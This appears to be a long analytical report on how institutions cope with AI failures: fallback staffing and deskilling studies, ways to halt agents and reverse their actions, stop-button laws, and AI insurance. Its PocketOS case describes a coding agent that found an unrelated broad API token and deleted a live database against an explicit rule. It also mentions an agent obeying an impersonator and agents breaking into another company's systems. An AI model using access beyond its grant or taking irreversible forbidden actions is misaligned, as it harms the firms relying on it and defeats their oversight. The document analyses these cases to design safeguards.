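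Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud, and has decided that its customers can go without payments for no more than 12 hours. If staff can bring back the old screening rules within three hours, the bank can lose the model and stay within that tolerance. It would exceed the tolerance if it had deleted the old rules and needed three days to write new ones.

Shelby objects that a time limit alone would never catch the credit-scoring failure, because the service was never down. This is right, but the gap is more in what firms do than in the law. The British rules require a time limit and let firms add other measures, so a lender could already treat an error rate above a certain level as a breach. Choosing that level is harder, particularly for a lender that does not learn its true error rate for months.

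The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, has a similar purpose. It requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, test their systems, report serious incidents and plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function.

Both systems also let regulators supervise certain suppliers directly. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 critical technology providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, though many firms reach their models through those clouds. In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers to designate as critical third parties. A parliamentary committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any, and in July Shelby wrote that commentators were still expecting major AI and cloud firms to be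 designated.

Designation gives regulators more information about a supplier and some power over how it prepares for failures. It does not provide a bank with another supplier, and it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

### When a fallback exists only on paper

Shelby sorts AI systems by how easily a firm could do without them. A firm can replace some with another model, and can manage without others for a while by returning to manual work or simpler software. Shelby calls the rest "irreducible", because the service can't run without them.

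Firms can easily put a system in the wrong group. They often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure, but Shelby argues that a fallback is a control only if the firm has enough people who can still do the job without the AI and who practise doing it. A firm that has let the old process decay has no working fallback, even if its risk register lists one.

In one of Shelby's examples, an AI assistant answers customers' questions, and a contact centre can take over if it fails. This works at first. But managers may see that the contact centre gets few calls and shrink it until it could no longer handle the calls if the AI failed. The service would then depend on the AI, even though the AI itself had not changed.

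Shelby gives no figures for how many fallbacks are fictional, and the examples are invented. The hospital incident reports described earlier offer some support, since staff carried out the downtime procedure successfully in only a minority of cases. A manager can easily check staffing by counting people and calls, but it is harder to tell whether people lose their skill when AI does part of the work.

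### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The date of each examination determined whether they used it.

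The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the people whose adenomas they would previously have found.

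The patients in the periods before and after may have differed, however, because the researchers did not assign them at random. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those that used AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below the original 28.4% even though most randomised trials have found that such AI increases detection. Something besides lost skill, such as healthier patients or less time for each one, may therefore have lowered the rate in the second period.

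Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but paid less attention because they were used to seeing the marks. Inattention would still be bad for patients during an outage, but a reminder might correct it faster than retraining. The study gives hospitals good reason to measure how well doctors work without AI, but its evidence is too weak to predict how much skill they will lose.

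### People who never learned the skill

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students who used a second version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design, did about as well in the exam as those without AI.

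Professionals can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), two Anthropic researchers, Shen and Tamkin, asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

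Both experiments were short, and neither tested anyone during a real outage. But they support Bainbridge's warning about operators who have never done the work by hand. When today's staff retire, their successors will need separate training to keep the fallback working.

Regular sessions without AI would give staff practice and show managers whether the fallback works. A hospital could switch off its colonoscopy AI on randomly chosen days and compare the results over several years. If the AI helps, some patients on those days would lose its benefit, so the hospital should hold no more sessions than it needs. For work such as reading scans, staff can practise on old cases instead, at no risk to patients.

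### A guaranteed minimum service

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to the people they serve to keep essential services going when an AI system is interrupted. The rules for each sector would set a minimum level of service, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep the water running, though it could be below normal. The authority that can order an AI system to stop should have its own plan for such interruptions, so that it does not depend on the system it is stopping.

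Perez says that no existing continuity law or AI law imposes this duty. American rules for health records, the electricity grid and banks require emergency and recovery plans, but none requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. Perez's claim is too broad for British banks, because a bank that must stay within its impact tolerance already has to provide some service in a severe failure, including a failure of AI. But the bank owes that duty to its regulators, while Perez wants institutions to owe one to the public. The financial rules also don't cover hospitals or utilities.

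The cost of keeping a service running without its AI depends mainly on the minimum level of service required. Suppose a bank once needed 400 people to answer customers' questions and now needs only 100, because an AI assistant handles the rest. Keeping the other 300 in reserve at £40,000 each would cost £12 million a year, which would probably cancel most of the savings from the assistant. But if only a quarter of the calls are urgent, such as those about stolen cards, the remaining 100 people could answer those and leave the other calls for later. They would need to practise working without the assistant, and two days of practice a year each would cost about £36,000 in wages.

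For other services, the fallback might be software. The bank with the fraud model could keep its old rules and update them occasionally, which would require a few specialists rather than a reserve of clerks. The old rules would stop less fraud, but they would let most payments through.

The duty would cost much more for a hospital that relies on AI to read most of its scans, because it could not hire radiologists for just an afternoon, and training new ones takes years. A strict minimum might also discourage hospitals from using AI that would save more lives on ordinary days than would be lost in an outage. That is a good reason to set the minimum low and limit it to urgent cases. Some minimum is still needed, because patients with a stroke or internal bleeding cannot wait nineteen days for a model to return.

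Perez leaves the level to each sector's regulators, who would have to decide which patients and payments can wait. They would do better to decide soon, because a hospital that still has its radiologists can keep enough of them in practice fairly cheaply, while one that has already let them go may need a decade to replace them.

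## Can an AI agent be stopped and its actions undone?

When a hospital's server crashes, it stops changing the records, so they stay as they are while technicians repair it. An AI agent that goes wrong may keep altering data, sending messages or moving money, and the effects remain after someone switches it off. Technicians have to halt the agent, find out what it did and reverse what they can, sometimes in systems that belong to other companies.

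Backups are also less useful against this kind of failure. Restoring a copy from before the agent's first mistake erases whatever staff have entered since. Reversing only the agent's changes would keep that work, but technicians would need a complete list, and people may already have acted on the changes. If an agent prices a £900 sofa at £90, correcting the price doesn't undo the orders customers have already placed.

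### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's main database. The next day, its founder, Jer Crane, posted an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when a login credential did not match. It searched for another credential and found an API token, a digital key for giving commands to an outside service, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it allowed any command on the company's account with Railway, which hosted its data. The agent used the token to delete the storage volume that held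 the live database, which took nine seconds.

PocketOS's routine backups were on the same volume and disappeared with it. The most recent copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway restored everything, according to its version of events, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company keeps off-site copies for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and the agent's command had only made backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. The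 lasting damage was therefore much smaller than it first appeared, though the rental firms still had about 30 hours of disruption.

PocketOS could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same command and asked for the data back. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they made it through Railway's website.

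Several ordinary safeguards were missing. The token should have worked only for web addresses. Crane says Railway offered no such limits, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that Railway had not made this option obvious. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation or wait before deleting the volume, and it stored the backups beside the data. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent separate backup of its own. A limited token would have prevented the deletion, and either a delay or a separate backup would have made it a minor problem.

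PocketOS did have one safeguard, an instruction telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote a "confession" saying that it had broken the rules and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging copy. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the rule clearly failed. Crane concludes that the service receiving a command has to enforce such limits. He is right, because if the agent's token had not permitted deletion, Railway's servers would have rejected the command whatever the model wrote.

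### Six places to halt an agent

An AI model only produces text. When that text contains a request to send an email or delete a file, a separate program carries it out, using whatever passwords and keys the program holds. This program is conventional software, as Perez points out, so people can stop it by conventional means such as cancelling a key. He identifies six places where people can intervene.

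| Where to halt it | Who usually controls this | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | A new copy of the program, if somebody or something restarts it elsewhere |
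| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program and any requests it has already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on outside systems; the power cut may also damage the logs |

Suppose a travel company's agent has booked flights, queued 200 emails for the evening and scheduled another task for midnight. If the provider stops the model, the agent will receive no new instructions, but the emails will still go out and the midnight task may still start unless the company cancels them separately. The company also has to ask the airlines to reverse the bookings, because a halt at any of the six places would not undo them.

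The order of these steps can also matter. Perez compares an agent to a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction may cause the explosion that operators are trying to avoid. An agent moving customer records between databases might have deleted them from the first but not yet written them to the second. If the agent is doing no immediate harm, staff should let it finish or reverse the current transfer before they shut it down. If it is deleting things it shouldn't, they should cut off its access at once and accept a half-finished task.

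Often no single firm can do all this. Perez cites as a precedent the response to the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers formed a voluntary group to contain it, but the group could not compel any member to act. Perez wants the law to require the firms behind an agent to agree on a plan for halting it before they deploy it. A deployer can already do part of this by listing whom to call, which keys to cancel and in what order, and keeping the list where the agent cannot change it.

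The firms also have to check who is giving the order. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. An escalator can have a stop button that anyone may press because an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, but a hospital could not safely let every visitor stop the agent that orders its drugs.

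Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of an agent's violations in advance, with an average warning of 3.7 steps. At two seconds per step, that is about seven seconds. Software could cancel a key in that time, but a person would probably still be reading the alert. For fast agents, the first halt therefore has to be automatic, like the voltage controls that Spain's grid lacked.

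### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses run by a non-profit organisation. The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements with a fixed set of rules and decided some cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

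In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies withdrew or suspended the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered it stopped in 58, and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. This also happens with much simpler machines. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest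 that people need to know a button is there for them to use.

Perez divided the remaining 632 cases, in which a stop was possible in principle, into those that lacked the legal authority to require a stop and those that lacked the technology to carry it out.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
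| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

American courts used a program called COMPAS for years to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It would have been easy to switch off, but nobody with the authority to withdraw it did so, despite evidence of inaccuracy and racial bias. By contrast, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. A legal order could not have enabled the car to detect the trailer. Among agentic systems of all kinds, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five.

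The 80% figure covers only incidents in the database, which probably leaves out cases where an engineer switched off a faulty system before it hurt anyone. It therefore does not show that people fail to stop four in five harmful AI systems, let alone that four in five are unstoppable. The figure also depends on the definition of a stop. After a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. He does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and it is hard to see why the two cases should be treated differently.

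Using language models to classify the incidents adds further uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60%. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often match. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 and 0.32. The models can also make the same mistake. When Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, he changed five. Still, 83% of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically involved no stop, so Perez's way of settling disagreements does not explain the main result.

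The finding about missing authority is much less secure. Perez instructed the models to treat deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, and both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If we counted those 249 as technical gaps instead, the share missing authority would fall from 80% to 41%. That would be reasonable because Perez acknowledges that platforms have no reliable technology for screening out such content in advance.

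The database also contains little evidence about agents like the one at PocketOS. Of the 30 agentic cases in which technology was missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. A car has brakes, and a regulator can suspend the permit of a company that runs self-driving taxis. Software agents are newer and work much faster, so their record may be quite different.

### Making actions reversible

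Because a halt may come too late, Perez also wants to limit what an agent can do irreversibly before it is stopped. One method, which he calls deferring finality, is to delay the permanent effect of an instruction so that an authorised person has time to cancel it. For instance, a bank could hold a transfer before settlement, or a mail system could keep a message for ten minutes before sending it.

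Recoverable deletion works in the same way. According to Abdelwahab, when Railway's software receives a request to delete a volume, it marks the volume and schedules the real deletion for the end of a waiting period. Railway emails the customer a link to restore the data. Within about a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour wait now applied to commands sent by software as well as those from the website.

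The wait means that somebody has to pay for two more days of storage, and that personal data a customer wanted to erase stays on the disk. It can also cause confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway user called meirelon ran the delete command repeatedly because the volumes stayed on the list, then reported that the command was broken. The 48-hour wait hadn't ended. An agent could misread the list in the same way and try something more drastic.

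Forty-eight hours may also be too short for anyone to notice a deletion. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon is permanently erased on Sunday afternoon, before most offices reopen. PocketOS noticed at once because its whole service had failed, but a company might not miss an archive of old invoices for months. Delayed deletion therefore does not replace backups that the agent cannot reach.

A company can keep backups out of an agent's reach by storing them in a separate account, under a login that appears nowhere on the machines the agent uses. The agent's own key might let it add new copies but not change or delete old ones. Perez recommends protecting other essential records in the same way. The most useful record for repairs is a log of every command. The service that receives the commands should write the log, because an agent that can edit its own log can destroy the list of actions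 to reverse. Perez would also entitle individuals to keep copies of their medical and financial records in a "vault" that no agent can enter.

A company can also return to an earlier version of the agent or its model. This is often the quickest remedy when an update has made things worse, provided the old version is still available and works with the current data. Microsoft's internal AI standard requires developers to describe how they would do this and how long the change would take to reach every user. Returning to an earlier version prevents further mistakes but does not restore anything the newer version has deleted.

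Crane prefers confirmation to delay. He wants services to refuse destructive commands until a person approves them through a channel the agent does not control, such as a text message. This is safer than a delay when nobody is likely to notice a mistake in time. But a manager who receives a hundred requests a day will soon approve them without reading them. Approval is best for rare and drastic actions, such as deleting a live database, and a delay is more practical for common ones.

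### A payment that waits

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers. It makes 25 payments an hour, averaging £5,000 each, over an eight-hour day, which comes to £1 million a day. At 9 a.m. a fault makes it start using the wrong account numbers, and at 3 p.m. a clerk notices. Let $r$ be the number of wrong payments per hour, $T$ the hours until somebody notices and cancels them, and $D$ the hours for which the bank holds each payment. The number that can no longer be cancelled is

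$$r \times \max(0,\; T - D)$$

Without a hold, 150 payments worth £750,000 have gone. With a four-hour hold, only the 50 payments from the first two hours, worth £250,000, have gone. With a 24-hour hold, the company can cancel all 150. But it has to cancel the payments themselves, because switching off the agent would leave them in the bank's queue to go out the next day.

The hold also delays every correct payment by a day. At an interest rate of 5%, delaying £1 million by a day costs the suppliers about £137, or £34,000 over 250 working days. If such a fault happens once in ten years and the company could recover half the money anyway, the hold saves an average of £37,500 a year, which is barely more than it costs. That cost excludes the harm to any supplier that cannot pay wages because the money is late.

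The bank would get much better value by holding only payments to new or changed account numbers. If these make up 5% of correct payments, the annual cost would fall to about £1,700. The hold would still catch all the wrong payments in this example, because they all go to unfamiliar accounts. It would not catch an agent that paid a regular supplier twice, but that money is usually easier to get back.

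Even a long hold on payments is useless if nobody checks them before it ends. Waiting is also dangerous in some work. A hospital, for example, should not hold an urgent drug order for a day in case it is wrong. So Perez wants to require delays only where the possible harm justifies them, with exceptions for emergencies.

### What the law requires

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system or service in only seven. The table compares the main European law with three American measures.

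| Measure | What it requires | Does it let officials order a running system to stop? | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A way for human overseers to interrupt a high-risk system | No | Adopted, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | No | In force |
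| New York's RAISE Act | Similar reports, normally within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems | Yes | Bill before a House subcommittee |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26 requires deployers to suspend use of a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one when an agent's work is spread across several companies. National authorities cannot use the stop button themselves. They can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market, but they may give the company up to 15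 working days to act.

These duties are not yet binding. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law in July moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The California and New York laws both require a report if, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But neither law gives the official who receives the report any power to interrupt the model, or specifies what that official should do next.

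The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The developer would have to preserve the model and its operating records, which would help investigators. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

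The bill would improve on using export controls for this purpose, as the government did with Fable 5 in June, because it would establish in advance who can give the order and how a company can challenge it. But Perez identifies several gaps: the secretary could act only after an incident, the order would bind the developer but not the cloud companies that run the agent's program, and it would have no expiry date or conditions for returning to service. A mistaken order could therefore interrupt services for weeks. Perez sensibly proposes that emergency orders lapse unless the government renews them on fresh evidence.

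Vietnam and South Korea have given officials more power to stop AI systems than the United States has. Under a Vietnamese law in force since March 2026, government agencies can require an AI system to be temporarily suspended after a serious incident. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the government and no agency has the job of preparing to use it.

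None of the four measures in the table would have helped PocketOS much. A coding agent at a small software company is probably not high-risk under the European act, and the American measures address catastrophes. Railway's 48-hour wait would have let Crane undo the deletion that afternoon. A legal duty on hosting companies to make large deletions recoverable would require little more than extra storage, and would also protect customers from their own mistakes. Legislators could adopt it without settling the much harder question of who should be able to switch off a frontier model.

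## Will insurance pay for damage done by AI?

A company that cannot undo what an AI agent has done may ask its insurer to pay for the damage. Whether the insurer must pay is often unclear, because most business policies do not mention AI. A policy that neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses may still cover them, which is known as silent cover. The insurer has probably not charged for the risk, and the customer cannot count on the money.

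Insurance policies were also once unclear about whether they covered cyberattacks. By 2020 Lloyd's of London was requiring insurers to state whether their property policies did. GovAI wants regulators to set a similar deadline for AI. In the meantime, insurers are excluding AI from some policies and adding it to others.

### Exclusions and new policies

General liability insurance pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. Many American insurers write these policies using standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026. Verisk described them to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

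| Form | What the insurer no longer pays for if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The language models behind AI agents fit this definition, even when the harm comes from an agent's actions. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that a court could also apply the words "arising out of" to many losses beyond the obvious ones.

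Insurers file such forms with state regulators, who have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions submitted so far, according to GovAI. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon. But a filing only shows that an insurer wants permission to use an exclusion, and nobody has published how many customers have one in their policies.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of pension funds. Another of its forms excludes any use, deployment or development of AI. Under wording that broad, a firm might lose cover for a claim because an employee used a chatbot for part of the work.

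Cyber insurers have mostly added cover for AI instead. AXA XL has offered an add-on for generative AI since October 2024, and Coalition added AI to its basic cyber policy in 2025. Coalition also sells cover for responding to deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings or images of real people. In 2024 criminals used a fake video of a finance chief to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. A policy like Coalition's could pay for responding to such a fraud, but the victim may need a separate crime policy to recover the stolen money.

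Some insurers also sell specialist AI policies. Munich Re has sold the oldest since 2018. Under this policy, a software company guarantees its customers a certain level of performance from a model, and Munich Re covers the cost if the model falls short. This could help with silent degradation if somebody measures the model's accuracy. Newer firms such as Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sell liability cover for wrong answers and for failures by agents. The highest limits so far are about $50 million.

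Leung and colleagues compared 26 policies, additions and exclusions with 55 ways AI can cause a loss. They found a public position on 461 of the combinations. Insurers said they covered the loss in 243 of these, excluded it in 91, and were unclear in the other 127. Most of the statements of coverage come from marketing material, so the contracts may cover less.

The cover on offer also doesn't match the losses people report. Insurers say seven products cover model drift, a gradual decline in accuracy, but a follow-up study of 3,054 AI incidents found none that involved it, perhaps because drift is rare or because people don't notice it. Only three products cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent loss.

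### A misread allergy

Suppose a clinic uses a program that summarises patients' notes, and one summary leaves out a penicillin allergy recorded in the notes. A doctor relies on the summary and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction that causes permanent brain damage. The patient sues the doctor, the clinic and the software company. Six policies might pay, although their wording varies between insurers.

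| Policy | Why it might pay | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's malpractice insurance | The doctor should have checked the allergy | The insurer may have added an AI exclusion |
| Clinic's general liability insurance | A patient was injured at the clinic | It usually excludes medical treatment, and CG 40 47 would exclude the AI error as well |
| Software company's professional insurance | The program was faulty | It often covers only financial losses |
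| Software company's product insurance | A product injured someone | The insurer may deny that software is a product, or use CG 35 08 |
| Either company's cyber insurance | A computer system was involved | Nobody broke in, and the system never stopped working |
| Specialist AI insurance | It names wrong answers as a covered loss | It may exclude bodily injury, or faults in the underlying model |

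The malpractice insurer is the most likely to pay, because a doctor is responsible for checking a prescription whatever software the clinic uses. The insurer would have based its premium on doctors' past mistakes, but it would be paying for a mistake that began with the program. It could then try to recover some of the money from the software company.

If the damages are $3 million and the doctor's policy has a limit of $1 million, the patient has to collect the other $2 million from the clinic and the software company. A small software company with no applicable insurance might go bankrupt before paying its share. Exclusions therefore affect the patient as well as the companies that accept them.

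The software company may face another dispute even if it has specialist cover. GovAI recommends that insurers exclude losses caused by the foundation model, because one fault in it could affect thousands of customers. An investigator would then have to find out whether the model missed the allergy or the company's own software removed it. The investigator could test this by giving the model the same note without that software, but this requires a log of exactly what the model received, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model by then. GovAI acknowledges that the exclusion is practically unenforceable without such records.

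### One mistake at thousands of firms

Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from a mistake by an AI provider.

A policy limit caps the size of each claim, but many customers can still claim at once. Suppose an insurer has sold 10,000 AI policies with a limit of $1 million each. In a normal year, 1% of customers claim the full amount, and the insurer pays $100 million. Then a provider that supplies 3,000 of the customers releases a faulty update, and half of those customers claim the full amount. The insurer owes another $1.5 billion, which is fifteen years of normal claims.

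If such an update came once in fifty years, it would add an average of $30 million a year to the claims. But keeping $1.5 billion ready for it would cost $150 million a year, assuming investors are paid a 10% return on that money. That is more than all the ordinary claims.

Hurricanes pose the same difficulty for insurers but are easier to define and measure. Leung and colleagues note that a fault in a model has no obvious scale of severity and no external trigger. They found no product on the market that covers an insurer's combined losses from one provider's failure.

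The danger may be fairly small for now. According to GovAI, each provider runs several models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI products keep a backup with another provider. Companies have also fixed the widespread flaws found so far before they caused a major loss. But the backups mainly help during an outage, because nothing prompts a clinic to switch when a model omits an allergy.

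Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. These precautions are sensible for an insurer, but the exclusion leaves customers without cover for the failures they can do least to prevent.

### How much silent cover is there?

GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent" in March 2026, meaning it came from policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. It cites another source for this figure and does not show the calculation. A high share is plausible, because specialist AI policies are new and small, while nearly every company has ordinary business insurance. But exposure is what insurers might have to pay, and courts may decide that many of these policies do not apply.

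The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in persuading firms that their existing policies are inadequate. His 36 co-authors, who include Kalinich and people from Anthropic, OpenAI, insurers and universities, did not necessarily endorse every claim.

GovAI's worst case is a disaster that causes about $100 billion of direct damage but costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Insurers would suddenly exclude AI, firms would stop adopting it, and investors would sell their shares in AI companies. GovAI compares this with the withdrawal of terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

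That comparison supports only a much smaller effect. By GovAI's figures, the deaths and destroyed property in 2001 cost about $56 billion in today's money, and the total loss was about $150 billion, less than three times as much. A loss of several trillion would be at least twenty times the direct damage. GovAI expects a larger effect partly because so much recent American growth has come from investment in AI. That is a reason to fear a crash, but investors could lose confidence in AI for other reasons, and better insurance would not prevent that.

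AIUC also estimates that the United States could lose about $200 billion of output if insurers fail to support AI. It started with a forecast by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI will make the economy 5.4%, or nearly $2 trillion, larger in ten years. The IMF scores the country's preparedness for AI at 0.77. AIUC assumed that poor insurance would lower the score to 0.71, that good insurance would raise it to 0.79, and that the benefit of AI would change in proportion. The two cases differ by about $205 billion of output in the tenth year. The arithmetic is correct, but there is no evidence that insurance would move the score by these amounts.

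Others in the industry are less alarmed. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, told analysts in October 2026 that there had been "very limited claim activity to date", as Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. He warned that broad exclusions would confuse customers. His colleague Nick Studer said that AI often just changes a familiar risk and that nobody can separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Studer was not certain that any risk is wholly unique to AI. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has a financial reason to oppose exclusions.

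Insurers have received few claims so far, which is encouraging about ordinary losses, but more may be on the way. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from the year before, according to GovAI, and lawsuits can take years to produce a payment. The low number of claims is also weak evidence about the risk of a fault that could hit thousands of customers at once, because an insurer would expect many good years before a year with such a fault.

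### Data, standards and prices

GovAI thinks insurers could offer large companies billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030, at least twenty times the highest limits today. Insurers would need to know much more about how AI systems fail, so GovAI proposes a shared database of incidents and near misses, similar to the one that helped anaesthetists. Insurers are usually reluctant to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors, but GovAI argues that they gain less by keeping AI data secret because it goes out of date within months.

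This argument also weakens the case for the database, because claims can take years to settle. GovAI therefore wants insurers to test each customer's system directly. Some tests would measure how often the system makes mistakes in normal use, and others would use attacks to find out how much harm it could do.

Standards would specify what customers should test and which precautions they should take. GovAI compares four existing standards and frameworks. Only AIUC-1 requires a system to reach set scores in tests, which are repeated every quarter. GovAI discloses that AIUC both wrote that standard and sells the insurance associated with it, and admits that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the others and keeps changing. Requiring test scores is sound in principle, because a count of successful attacks is more informative than a customer's statement that it has defences. An insurer that writes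 its own standard has a reason to make it strict, since it pays when a certified system fails, but a strict standard also loses it customers.

The test results would feed into the premium:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{usage} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Severity is the average cost of a claim, and probability is the chance of a claim each time somebody uses the system. The next two adjustments reflect the system's safeguards and the customer's industry, and the last accounts for accumulation, the risk of many claims from one cause.

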